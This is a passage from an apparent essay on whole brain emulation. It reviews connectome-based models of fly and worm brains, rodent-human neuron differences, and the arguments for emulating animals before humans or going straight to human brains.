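Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, g is the input arriving through its synapses, and T (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage responds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike raises or lowers g in the cells downstream by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and the effect fades within milliseconds. The 0.275 was the only free parameter, and the team took the others from earlier measurements and models.

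The researchers first stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. At a stimulation rate of 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

A broader test used 106 cell types that the team could switch on with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 of them would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right about 95% of the types, but always predicting "no response" would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. The more informative result is that the model identified 10 of those 14 with one false positive. Its overall score is 91% with this screen included and 84% without it.

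Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to make by counting synapses alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would drive it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons suppress the other group's effect, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in flies.

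The model's failures are also useful. It was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, probably because Phantom works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. No neuron in the model fires without input, so Phantom had nothing to switch off. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which are missing from the fly's wiring diagram as they are from the worm's.

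The worm and fly studies tested different things, so their results don't show that wiring predicts activity in flies but not in worms. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about the fly's feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already understood well, and they warned that their model's firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

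At least one member of Shiu's team has since moved to Eon Systems, the company whose simulated fly walked and groomed in March 2026. *MindStudio's What Is Brain Emulation?* credits Eon with mapping every neuron of the fly's brain, but the map that Shiu and colleagues used came from FlyWire. Walking is also weaker evidence for the brain model than it looks, because a simulated body needs software to turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, and good software could produce convincing steps even if the brain model were poor. The obvious control is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the behaviour survives, as Shiu and colleagues did with MN9.

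### Training the fly's visual system

Researchers can also fill in what a scan can't show by training the model on the task the circuit performs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the fly's motion-detection pathways in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. They pieced the wiring together from partial reconstructions and repeated it across 721 identical columns, so the model represents a typical eye rather than any particular fly's.

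They assumed that neurons of one type share properties, and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a response time for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of types that connect. Without the connectome there would have been more than a million. The team then showed the model film clips and adjusted the unknowns, using the methods engineers use to train AI, until a small decoding network could read the motion in the clips from the model's activity. The training used no recordings from flies.

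They trained 50 versions and compared the predictions with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Many visual neurons respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening, and experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction was correct for all 32, and the version that did best at the task was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect direction. Versions with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted which cells prefer brightening or darkening, but predicted direction poorly.

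Good performance didn't guarantee the right mechanism. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. The 50 versions fell into three groups: T4c preferred upward motion in one, downward motion in another, and neither in the last. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the group with the opposite preference to real flies had an error only about 0.4% higher than the correct group. This is another example of degeneracy, here in a network with a real wiring diagram. Knowing how T4c behaves in real flies was enough to identify the correct group, which also determined the preferences of two other cell types that feed into T4c.

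### How many neurons someone has to record

Researchers may not need to record a whole brain if one measurement can determine several others. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). According to the summary of their theory in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to determine which one occurs.

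Once the wiring is known, only a few numbers per neuron might remain unknown. A long recording of one neuron contains thousands of measurements, and each depends partly on the other neurons that feed into that neuron, directly or through intermediaries. By this rough count, a few well-placed recordings could plausibly constrain the unknown numbers for many neurons that nobody recorded.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that the density of the wiring matters too. They used artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits as stand-ins for brains, and trained a copy of each on the same task, giving it the original's wiring but not its connection strengths. Activity in the copy and the original correlated at 0.85 when neurons had 10% of their possible connections, but at only 0.38 when they had 80%. If the copy also received noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above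 0.9 at every density. The results are encouraging because brains are sparsely connected, and they are also a good reason to find ways of reading synaptic strength from a scan.

This slightly weakens the case for emulating animals first. If a small sample of neurons is enough, it matters less that nobody can record most of a human brain. But the result will carry over to a real brain only if the model's equations have the right form. In the worm they didn't, because no choice of synaptic strengths could make up for the missing chemical signals. Researchers also need to check that a small sample was enough by recording many of the neurons the model had to predict, and they can do that for most of a brain only in small animals.

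### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The best matched data from a mammal come from MICrONS, a project that mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and published its main results in 2025. The Allen Institute helped lead the reconstruction. Software detected 523 million synapses in the volume, which holds about 120,000 neurons, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers have matched recordings from the living animal to cells in the scan for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons, roughly one in ten of the neurons in the volume and one in 6,000 of those in the mouse's brain.

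MICrONS therefore meets the demand for wiring and activity from the same brain, but only for a fragment. Fibres enter the cube from other parts of the brain, and the scan can't show where they began or what signals they carried during the recording. A fragment also has no behaviour to test. Modellers have used the cube's wiring as a starting point for artificial networks, which did better at decision-making tasks than networks without it. That may help people who design such networks, but it doesn't show that the networks reproduce what the mouse's neurons did.

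The next step is a volume of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain. So for now, the mouse allows component checks and some circuit tests, but not the whole-system check that is supposed to be the main advantage of emulating an animal first.

### Whether small brains make errors cheap

Small brains make it cheaper to try something, see it fail and try again. Images of an entire worm at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 4 to 12 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, while a mouse brain would need about 100,000 times as much. Researchers already have about ten worm connectomes to compare. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstruction cost about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map. At $100 per neuron, a larval zebrafish brain would cost around $10 million, while Schons cites an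 estimate of billions for a mouse brain.

Starting with animals probably helps more by allowing experiments on living subjects than by reducing computing. To find out which neurons matter for feeding, Shiu and colleagues silenced 200 model neurons one at a time at eight levels of stimulation, or 1,600 combinations. At the speed of Fudan University's human-sized simulation, 1,600 one-second trials would take 29 to 53 hours, which a well-funded project could afford. The team also tested the model's predictions by switching on one cell type after another in living flies, using ten flies per type. A project that started with a human brain couldn't repeat those experiments in people.

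The saving from starting with small brains applies only to errors they share with large ones. Worm and fly emulations can reveal that a model is missing a whole class of signals or needs some activity at rest. They are less useful for learning to trace mammalian neurons, whose size and complicated shapes make proofreading harder. Many of the worm's neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, so rules for inferring function from its anatomy may not transfer to mammals at all. A mouse emulation would reveal more of the errors that matter in mammals, but not those caused by differences between mouse and human neurons.

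### What behaviour can reveal

Running an animal emulation tests every part of the model at once, along with the assumption that no part is missing. In BAAIWorm, for example, removing the neurons' fine branches or their gap junctions disrupted activity across the network and impaired the simulated worm's forward movement, so these errors in the anatomy were visible in its behavior.

Researchers disagree about how much a whole-brain test adds in the fly. Some analyses of the fly connectome find short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that a fault could affect distant parts of the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds instead that small, largely independent groups of neurons best describe the brain's activity, and that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If that is correct, researchers could validate much of the fly's brain circuit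 by circuit. But the analysis predicts activity from wiring, which is the step that failed in the worm, and the paper leaves the question to future stimulation experiments.

Behaviour can also look right when the mechanism is wrong, as with the T4c cells that preferred the wrong direction. Behaviour still gives some evidence about the mechanism. Across the 50 versions of the fly's visual system, those that performed better tended to have more realistic direction tuning (a correlation of 0.60). That correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a behavioural test works best alongside recordings from inside the brain.

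Sandberg and Bostrom's most demanding test for an animal emulation is whether it still gives a response that the animal learned before the scan. No one has yet run this test on an emulation. It is probably the most relevant test for a human emulation meant to preserve a particular person. Discovering that memories are lost also seems less troubling in an animal than in a human, though emulating animals raises welfare questions too.

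### How strict the order is

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much earlier each animal's brain could be emulated than a human's if computing power were the bottleneck. A mouse brain has about 0.1% of the synapses of a human one. They expected the computing power a dollar buys to grow tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one at the same level of detail. For a macaque, with 14% of the synapses, the lead would be only three to five years. They thought full human emulations should be possible before mid-century if models at the level of ion channels and voltages were enough.

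"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate straight away. Computers were powerful enough, but nobody has produced an accepted emulation of one since. Dates based on computing power are therefore a poor guide to when animal emulations will arrive.

Researchers have not followed the roadmaps' order either. Work on the fly overtook work on the worm before anyone had emulated a worm, helped by a complete connectome, well-studied circuits and fly strains in which light can activate a chosen cell type. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that the first organism emulated might be an invertebrate more complex than the worm. The fly example supports skipping an animal when the next, more complex one offers better data. It gives less support to going directly to humans, because researchers can record and manipulate human brains far less freely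 than fly brains.

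## The case for going straight to a human brain

The field's main roadmaps all put animals first, so the case for going straight to humans has to be pieced together from arguments that were mostly about other subjects. Human neurons and wiring differ from those of other mammals, so much of what builders learned from a mouse emulation might be wrong for a person. Animal emulations might also suffer. A human emulation could tell its builders what was wrong with it, which a mouse can't do. And human emulation might become possible soon after mouse emulation, or even before it, which would leave little reason to wait.

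The evidence for the claim about species differences comes from neuroscientists who weren't writing about emulation. The claim about timing adapts a scenario that Sandberg and Bostrom raised as a warning. The other two claims are reconstructions.

### Rat and human neurons compared

Most of what researchers know about how a neuron combines its inputs comes from rodents. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) checked this knowledge against human tissue that surgeons had removed from the temporal lobes of patients with epilepsy. They studied pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, from its fifth layer. Each of these cells has a long dendrite, or input-collecting branch, that reaches towards the brain's surface.

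Most rat cells fired in rapid bursts when given just enough current to make them fire, but few human cells did (70 recordings from 18 rats, 39 from six patients). Input resistance, which measures how much the voltage changes for a given current, was also higher in the far dendrites of human cells, with a median of 35.1 megaohms compared with 15.7 in rats (26 recordings from seven patients, 72 from 19 rats). This suggested that human dendrites had fewer open channels, so the team pulled small patches of membrane off the dendrites and measured the current through one type of channel, called HCN. The median current was 4.6 picoamps in humans and 13.1 in rats, although all 34 human patches came from two patients.

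Steady voltages faded at the same rate in human and rat dendrites, halving over about 455 micrometres on the way to the cell body. But human dendrites are much longer, so input at the far end has little effect on whether the cell fires. In one human neuron, spikes that started 1.26 millimetres from the cell body faded out before reaching it. In a human emulation with rat-like ion channels, cells would probably fire bursts when they shouldn't.

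The same laboratory then compared layer 5 neurons from ten mammals, from the Etruscan shrew to humans. MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* (2021) reports that in every species except humans, larger neurons had more densely packed ion channels, which kept the number of channels per volume of cortex the same. *One Disorder, Two Brains*, a 2026 review of mouse models of epilepsy, puts the human conductance per volume of cortex at about a quarter of the predicted value.

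This is probably the best evidence for the direct route. Suppose builders had first emulated animals from shrews to macaques, measuring the channels in each. The rule would have held every time, so they would have given their first human emulation far too many channels. Adding more animals would have made them more confident in the rule, unless they had included an ape that shared the human pattern.

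The human tissue came from people with epilepsy, so illness or treatment may explain part of the difference. In the 2018 study, the team used adults of both species and sliced the tissue in the same way. To mimic transport, they also kept some rat tissue for 25 minutes in the cooler that carried the human samples, and this didn't affect the results. But they couldn't rule out effects of the disease, the drugs or the anaesthetic.

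### Faster dendrites and a disputed number

Differences between individual cells don't always change what a circuit does. Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of rat and human neocortex (*Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, 2025). A signal took about 1.1 milliseconds to get from one cell to the next in both species (19 rat pairs and 17 human pairs), even though the shortest route averaged 402 micrometres in humans and 260 in rats among the pairs they reconstructed.

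Axons carried spikes at about 0.85 metres a second in both species, so the human cells had to make up the time with faster signals in their dendrites. Spikes travelled back along the dendrites 47% faster in human cells (62 human cells, 46 rat), and imitation synaptic signals travelled towards the cell body 26% faster (24 cells of each). In the team's models, the inward signals were faster mainly because of the size of the dendritic tree around the cell body. A scan would show this size, so a builder might get the speed right without knowing in advance that human cells were different.

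Membrane capacitance is harder to get from a scan. It measures how much charge a patch of membrane stores at a given voltage, and it helps to set how quickly a cell responds. In a simple patch of membrane, the time constant is

τ = R_m × C_m

where R_m is the membrane's resistance and C_m its capacitance, each for a standard area. If the resistance stays the same, halving the capacitance makes the cell respond twice as fast.

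The usual value for C_m is about 1 microfarad per square centimetre. In *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* (2016), Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues reported only about 0.5 for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3. They first inferred this by fitting a model to the cells' voltages, then measured it directly in balls of membrane pulled off around the nucleus. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues used the same direct method on layer 5 neurons and got about 0.9 in both rats and humans.

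Both results could be right, since they come from different layers. But Oláh and colleagues, who included Idan Segev from the 2016 team, measured cells in layers 2 and 3 again and found no significant difference between the species (p = 0.06, about 20 cells from each). A result that close to the usual threshold doesn't show that the values are equal, though a twofold difference should have been easier to detect. Nine years after the first report, even with living human cells to measure, researchers still disagreed about one basic property of one kind of neuron. A team that skips animals would still have to settle many disputes like this one.

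### Ten times as many connections between inhibitory cells

*Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (2022), by Sahil Loomba, Moritz Helmstaedter and colleagues, is the key comparison of wiring. They mapped cortex from two people and one macaque and compared it with five mouse connectomes, about 1.6 million synapses in all. The human samples came from tumour operations, in which surgeons had to cut through tissue that the disease hadn't primarily affected. This avoided the concern that years of epilepsy treatment had changed the synapses.

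Interneurons, which mostly inhibit nearby cells, made up about 2.5 times as large a share of the neurons in macaque and human cortex as in mouse cortex. Even so, the balance of inhibition and excitation that pyramidal neurons received hardly changed. The extra interneurons were mainly of a type that tends to connect to other interneurons, and that tendency was stronger in humans. Together, these changes made the network of connections between interneurons about ten times as large in humans as in mice.

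Nobody knows what this network does. *Silence for thought* (Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, 2022) cites theoretical work suggesting that networks like it could hold recent events in memory for longer. If so, a mistake in modelling these cells might barely affect an emulated mouse but seriously damage an emulated person's working memory. This is speculative, and the human data in the comparison come from two people.

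Other researchers put more weight on the similarities. *Comparing mouse and human brains* (Wong, Chou and colleagues, 2023), a commentary on a study of how excitatory cells drive inhibitory ones, describes the small inhibitory circuits of the two species as strikingly similar. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) reviews evidence across mammals and finds cell types and the electrical properties of pyramidal neurons remarkably consistent. Even in Loomba's data, a human pyramidal neuron receives only about 15,000 synapses, compared with 12,000 in a mouse, although human cortex is three times as thick.

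These findings are compatible, because two species can share a type of circuit but have it in very different numbers. For example, *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* reports that one class of layer 5 neuron makes up 20–30% of that layer's excitatory cells in mice but only 2–6% in humans. The human cells are still as distinctive in gene expression and electrical behaviour as their mouse counterparts.

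### Whether the method carries over

A defender of animal emulations can accept all of this and reply that builders need a method for getting the right numbers out of a scan, and that a method developed on mice might work for humans even if the mouse's numbers don't.

Some species differences are not a problem, because a scan shows them directly. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, against 5.5 for rodents. A human emulation wouldn't need the rodent figure, since the software would trace the actual dendrites. A scan would also show the extra connections between interneurons, provided it can identify which cells are inhibitory.

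Channel density is a better test of the reply, because an electron microscope barely shows channels. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues built a model of a rat neuron and lengthened it to human size in two ways. In the first version they kept channel density constant, so the longer dendrite had more channels. In the second they kept the total number of channels constant, so a dendrite k times as long had 1/k of the density. Only the second version behaved like a human cell.

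The researchers also made real rat neurons behave like human ones. When they held the voltage at the cell body to stop it from firing, the spikes in the dendrite became narrow and weak, like those in human neurons. When they held the dendrite's voltage instead, the cell body stopped bursting. They concluded that human layer 5 neurons are approximately stretched rat neurons.

This supports the reply. The rule of keeping the same number of channels and spreading them along the measured dendrite carries over from rats to humans, and the dendrite's length can be measured from the scan. But researchers could only pick that rule after measuring human cells, because data from the other nine mammals would have led them to the wrong one.

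Stretching may not be enough either. *Modeling Reveals Human–Rodent Differences in H-Current Kinetics Influencing Resonance* fitted a rodent model's set of channels to recordings from a human layer 5 neuron. The fit required changing many of the conductances and the way HCN channels open and close. HCN channels have a stronger effect in human neurons than in rodent ones, yet the fitted model had a lower maximum HCN conductance, because more of the channels were open at the relevant voltages. A model built from a scan that counted every channel perfectly would still give the wrong current if it used the rodent rule for how the channels open.

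So the evidence on species differences strongly supports measuring human tissue, but gives much weaker support for skipping a mouse emulation. A working mouse emulation would rule out several errors, listed in the table, that could ruin a human one. The table's judgements are reconstructions, since no one has emulated a mouse.

| Possible error in a human emulation | Would success with a mouse rule it out? |
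|---|---|
| The scan misses something that all mammalian brains need, such as a class of chemical signals | Largely, unless the builders tuned the mouse model to hide the gap |
| Software traces mammalian neurons badly | Mostly, though human neurons are longer and there are far more of them |
| Fixing and scanning the brain destroys learned memories | Yes, for the kinds of memory a mouse can show in its behaviour |
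| Ion channels have the wrong density or opening rules for human cells | No |
| The model mishandles the large network between interneurons | No, because mice barely have one |
| Speech, reflection or memories of a life come out wrong | No |

A macaque emulation would cover more of the list, because macaque cortex, like human cortex, has a larger proportion of interneurons. It still wouldn't reveal the problem with ion channels, since macaques follow the same rule as shrews and rats. Researchers can find that problem only in human cells, whether or not anyone emulates an animal.

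### Animals that suffer and people who can talk

If emulated brains can feel pain, debugging a mouse emulation could be cruel, because builders would repeatedly run faulty versions to find out what was wrong. A search like the one Shiu and colleagues made in their fly model would mean 1,600 runs of an emulated mouse with a deliberately damaged brain. Going straight to a human brain would avoid those runs but move the risk of suffering to people.

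One argument for starting with a human is that a human emulation could describe its own faults. A mouse emulation that has lost its sense of smell may just seem uninterested in food, and its builders would have to guess why. A human emulation could say that coffee smells of nothing, that one hand feels numb, or that the last ten years are missing. Each report would point the builders to a part of the model to check, assuming the emulation could speak and its reports were reliable. But the builders would get these reports only after starting the emulation, so the reports couldn't help them decide whether to start it.

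### Which technology comes last

In Sandberg and Bostrom's scenarios, how much warning society gets before a human emulation arrives depends on whether scanning, neuroscience or computing matures last. They thought all three were unlikely to mature at the same time.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, a mouse emulation would run years before a human one. A human attempt would come suddenly only if someone spent enough to buy that power early.

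If neuroscience is the last obstacle, the jump to a human brain could be sudden. Suppose fast microscopes and powerful computers already exist, and researchers then discover how to infer a synapse's strength from its appearance. Even relatively small projects could then make the jump. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that extra funding scales up facilities more easily than it improves understanding, so money wouldn't speed up the discovery much, but it could scale up the demonstration projects very fast afterward.

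A late breakthrough in scanning resolution could bring a sudden jump to human brains, since the same improved microscope works on any species. If microscopes can already resolve enough detail but are too slow, somebody has to pay for thousands of them, and the date depends on investors or governments. That would give some warning, because thousands of electron microscopes are hard to hide.

A project could also image a preserved human brain, store the images, and reconstruct the brain from them years later, once neuroscientists knew how to interpret them. The slowest step, imaging, would already be finished by then, so a human attempt would come more suddenly than in any of the other scenarios.

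A human emulation coming *before* a mouse emulation is harder to imagine. A mouse brain takes fewer resources to scan, store and simulate than a human brain at the same level of detail, so the order can't be explained by technology alone. People would have to choose it, perhaps because they had worked out their rules on human tissue and no longer cared about emulating mice.

The computing power an emulation needs also depends on its level of detail. In Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, simulating a human brain in real time takes 10^18 calculations a second with simple spiking neurons and 10^22 with ion channels and voltages in each part of the cell. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses, so a mouse emulation at the finer level would need about 10^19, ten times as much as a human emulation at the coarser one. If spiking neurons were good enough, a human emulation could need less computing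 power than an unnecessarily detailed mouse emulation.

But someone would first have to find out that spiking neurons were detailed enough. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the earliest emulations to need more detail than later ones, because there wouldn't yet be enough test systems to show what could be left out. Skipping animals removes most of those test systems, so a cautious team would include ion channels just in case and need up to 10,000 times as much computing. That makes computing more likely to be the last obstacle, in which case animal emulations would be feasible before human ones anyway.

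The possibility that human emulation will become feasible suddenly is also a weak reason to skip the mouse. If the missing piece of neuroscience made both emulations possible in the same year, the mouse emulation would cost far less, and the builders could run it while still scanning the human brain. The argument from timing shows that a human attempt could come with little preparation, but not that it should.

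### Where a whole human brain would come from

Surgeons can supply pieces of living cortex, but a whole brain has to come from someone who has died or is dying. Ordinary donated brains are a poor source. They often reach a brain bank hours after death, when cells have begun to break down. If technicians then soak the brain in fixative, the chemical reaches the middle slowly, and the tissue there keeps decaying in the meantime.

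Pumping the fixative through the blood vessels is much quicker. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which they had tested on rabbits and pigs. They perfused the brain with glutaraldehyde, which bonds proteins to one another and locks the cells' structure in place. Over several hours they added enough ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, to stop ice from forming. They then cooled the brain to −135 °C, which turned it into a glassy solid that could be stored for a very long time.

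Electron microscope images of the rewarmed tissue showed well-preserved cell membranes and synapses. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that had offered prizes for this kind of preservation, awarded one for the rabbit brain in 2016 and another for the pig brain in 2018. So although the direct route skips animal emulations, even its preservation step depended on animal experiments.

The images show that fine anatomy survives in the places where people looked. Nobody has traced all the connections in a brain preserved this way, let alone emulated one. It's also unclear whether the brain keeps all the molecular detail an emulation would need, partly because no one knows which details those are. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that fixation for emulation has to preserve much larger volumes than ordinary neuroscience requires, with far less tolerance for damage. A pig's brain is only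 about a tenth the size of a human one, so the method still needs some scaling up.

The animals were under anaesthetic, with good circulation, when the procedure began. After a natural death, clots and swelling can block small vessels and leave patches of brain without fixative. A team would probably have to start within minutes of death, or before death where the law allowed it, to get comparable results in a person.

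A preserved brain may also come without its spinal cord, which holds some of the body's learned control. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a generic model of the cord might be enough, though the emulation could need months of subjective time to adapt to it, like a patient in rehabilitation. Builders could use a mouse to find out whether a generic cord works at all, but if they took the direct route, a person would be the first to try one.

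The biggest drawback for validation is that such a brain usually comes with no recordings of its neurons. The donor may have left medical records and perhaps an MRI scan. A few donors may also have left recordings from electrodes implanted because of epilepsy. Without good recordings of the donor, the builders could check only that the emulation's brain activity was normal for a human.

A project could recruit healthy donors, record them for years and teach them things to test for later in the emulation. The wait for a brain would be much longer than with animals, though. Researchers can train a mouse, record from it and preserve its brain within a few months, while a donor who signs up at sixty may live for another thirty years.

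## Checking models against slices of human brain tissue

Living tissue from surgery avoids that wait. Surgeons remove pieces of cortex during epilepsy and tumour operations, and researchers can cut these into acute slices, thin sections that stay active in a dish for hours. A team taking the direct route could use these slices for the component checks that other teams would do in mice.

Nobody seems to have run the full procedure, so the version here is a reconstruction from what different laboratories do separately:

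1. Researchers collect the tissue from the operating theatre, slice it and keep it alive.
2. They make its neurons fire one at a time and record how the others respond.
3. They fix the same slice and scan it with an electron microscope.
4. Modellers who haven't seen the recordings build a model from the scan.
5. Somebody compares the model's predictions with the recordings.

Modellers who see only the scan can't tune their model to the recordings, so a good match means that the scan and their rules for interpreting it were enough to predict the recordings. They would have to work out those rules beforehand on other slices, preferably from other patients.

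Laboratories already keep human slices alive and record from them. They have also scanned human cortex, but the tissue in the best-known scan went straight into fixative. A team in Zurich has recorded from cells and then scanned the synapses between them, but in mice. The nearest example of building a model from a scan and scoring it on separate experiments is in the fly, where the wiring and the experiments came from different animals.

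### Recording from human neurons

Peng and Mittermaier's group at the Charité hospital in Berlin transports brain tissue from the operating theatre in ice-cold, oxygenated artificial cerebrospinal fluid. The researchers then slice it and store the slices at room temperature, where neurons and synapses keep working for more than 24 hours (Peng and Mittermaier, 2026, *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024*). Medical Xpress (2024) reports a limit of two days.

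Experimenters record from a neuron by patch clamping, which means pressing a fine glass pipette against its membrane until the two seal together. The pipette measures the cell's voltage and can also inject current to make it fire. With pipettes on n neurons, experimenters can test n(n − 1) possible connections by making each neuron fire in turn. A connection can run in either direction, so two neurons give two tests and ten give 90.

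Attaching a pipette to a neuron works about 80% of the time, so only about one attempt in ten to record ten neurons at once would succeed completely (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The Berlin group now rinses a failed pipette in detergent and tries again, which raised the average number of neurons recorded with its ten-pipette equipment from 7.9 to 9.2. In *High-throughput microcircuit analysis of individual human brains through next-generation multineuron patch-clamp* (2019), the group reports recording up to 99 neurons from one patient, and testing 300 to 700 possible connections, within a day of slicing.

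In *Local Connectivity and Synaptic Dynamics in Mouse and Human Neocortex*, Campagnola, Seeman and colleagues (2021) used similar methods on mouse and human neurons. They tested 2,546 possible connections between human neurons and found 199 actual ones. In mice, they tested 20,287 and found 1,466. They made each neuron fire eight times in quick succession, then four more times after a pause, to see how its synapses weakened or strengthened with use and how fast they recovered.

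In layers 2 and 3, one spike from a human excitatory cell raised the voltage of another by 0.37 millivolts, compared with 0.10 in mice. If the receiving cell was inhibitory, the figures were 0.93 and 0.27. A human model with mouse synapses would therefore underestimate these responses by a factor of three or four. Human excitatory synapses also recovered faster, mostly within half a second, and their responses varied much less from one spike to the next. Some of the differences may be due to brain region rather than species, because the mouse tissue came from visual cortex and the human tissue from the frontal and temporal lobes. In layer 4, for example, 1 of 143 tests found a connection between human excitatory cells, compared with 45 of 464 between mouse ones.

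The largest of these human datasets comes from Berlin. For *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions* (2025), Planert, Mittermaier and colleagues recorded 1,479 pyramidal neurons from 23 patients with epilepsy and found 1,419 connections in 9,834 tests. The median response to a spike was 0.46 millivolts, but individual connections ranged from about 0.1 to 6 millivolts. The cells fell into four electrical types, and the strength of a connection depended on the types of both cells. For example, synapses between cells with slow spikes were stronger than synapses between cells with fast spikes in 10 of the 11 patients in whom the team compared them. This consistency is encouraging for applying a rule found in one person's tissue to another person's brain.

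Peng, Bjelde and colleagues (2024), in *Directed and acyclic synaptic connectivity in the human layer 2-3 cortical microcircuit*, examined connections between neurons in brain tissue from epilepsy and tumour patients. In rodent studies, pairs of neurons that connect in both directions are up to four times as common as chance would predict, but in the human tissue they were no more common than chance. Loops, in which a signal can pass through several cells and return to the first, were rarer than chance. The team also trained simulated networks to recognise spoken digits. To match a random network of 200 neurons, a network with the human pattern needed 25% fewer neurons, while one with the rodent pattern needed twice as many. Peng and Mittermaier warn that the simulation was deliberately simple, and that differences in brain region, age and sampling may explain part of the contrast with rodents.

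Modellers could check several kinds of prediction about a scanned slice against results like these. Predicting which cells connect would test how well the software traced the scan, while predicting the size of each response would test the mapping from structure to function. Scoring connection predictions by the percentage correct could mislead. Planert and colleagues found that 15.8% of pairs were connected after excluding damaged cells and badly angled slices, so a model that predicted no connections would be right about 84% of the time.

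### Connections that recordings miss

Recordings from a slice are imperfect ground truth. *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit of the adult mouse and human cortex* (Seeman, Campagnola and colleagues, 2018) treats connection rates measured in slices as a lower bound, partly because slicing cuts axons. It cites one estimate that slicing removes nearly half of the connections.

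The loss can be much smaller if researchers choose their cells well. Campagnola and colleagues used slices 0.35 millimetres thick and recorded from cells well below the surface and within about 0.2 millimetres of each other. Using their mouse data, they estimated that correcting for severed axons would raise the connection rate by only 5 to 10%, and correcting for the cells' depth by 5 to 20%. Correcting for connections hidden by electrical noise had a far larger effect, raising the estimated rate by 30 to 50% for excitatory connections and up to threefold for inhibitory ones.

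If a model predicts a weak inhibitory connection that nobody recorded, the model may still be right. Scanning the same slice would help settle such disagreements by showing whether the synapse exists and whether slicing had cut the axon leading to it.

### From the size of a synapse to its strength

The studies by Campagnola, Planert and their colleagues used biocytin, a stain that shows a recorded neuron's shape under a light microscope. To learn how a synapse's appearance relates to its strength, researchers also need to image the recorded cells with an electron microscope, as Simone Holler and colleagues did in mice in 2021.

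The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes the experiment. The researchers inserted electrodes into two neighbouring neurons in a slice of mouse neocortex, made one fire and measured the response in the other. They also injected dye into both cells, reconstructed their branches under a light microscope, and marked every place where the first cell's axon touched the second cell. Then they used an electron microscope to find which contacts were synapses and measure them. Larger synapses produced stronger responses.

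Before this, it wasn't clear that anatomy could predict strength. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* describes earlier recordings from pairs of rat neurons in which responses varied 20-fold but depended only weakly on the number of synapses. Simulations suggested that most of the variation came from differences in how likely each synapse was to release transmitter. The stain in those experiments hid the synapses' fine structure, so the researchers couldn't check whether synapse size explained the variation.

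Holler's team also found that one synapse can release several packets of transmitter at once, as Jones, in *Flexible Synapse Strength May Underpin Mammal Brain's Complexity*, reports. This makes a rule based on size harder to write. In the standard description of a synapse, the average response is

average response = N × p × q

where N is the number of release sites, p is the chance that each releases a packet, and q is the response to one packet. Take a synapse with two sites and p = 0.8, and another with eight sites and p = 0.2. Both release 1.6 packets per spike on average. But the first fails to release anything 4% of the time (0.2²) and the second 17% of the time (0.8⁸). A rule that predicted average strength perfectly could still give an emulation synapses that were too reliable or too erratic.

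The obvious next experiment is to repeat the Zurich work in human slices. The mouse rule may not hold there, because Campagnola and colleagues found that human synapses are stronger and steadier than mouse synapses.

### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

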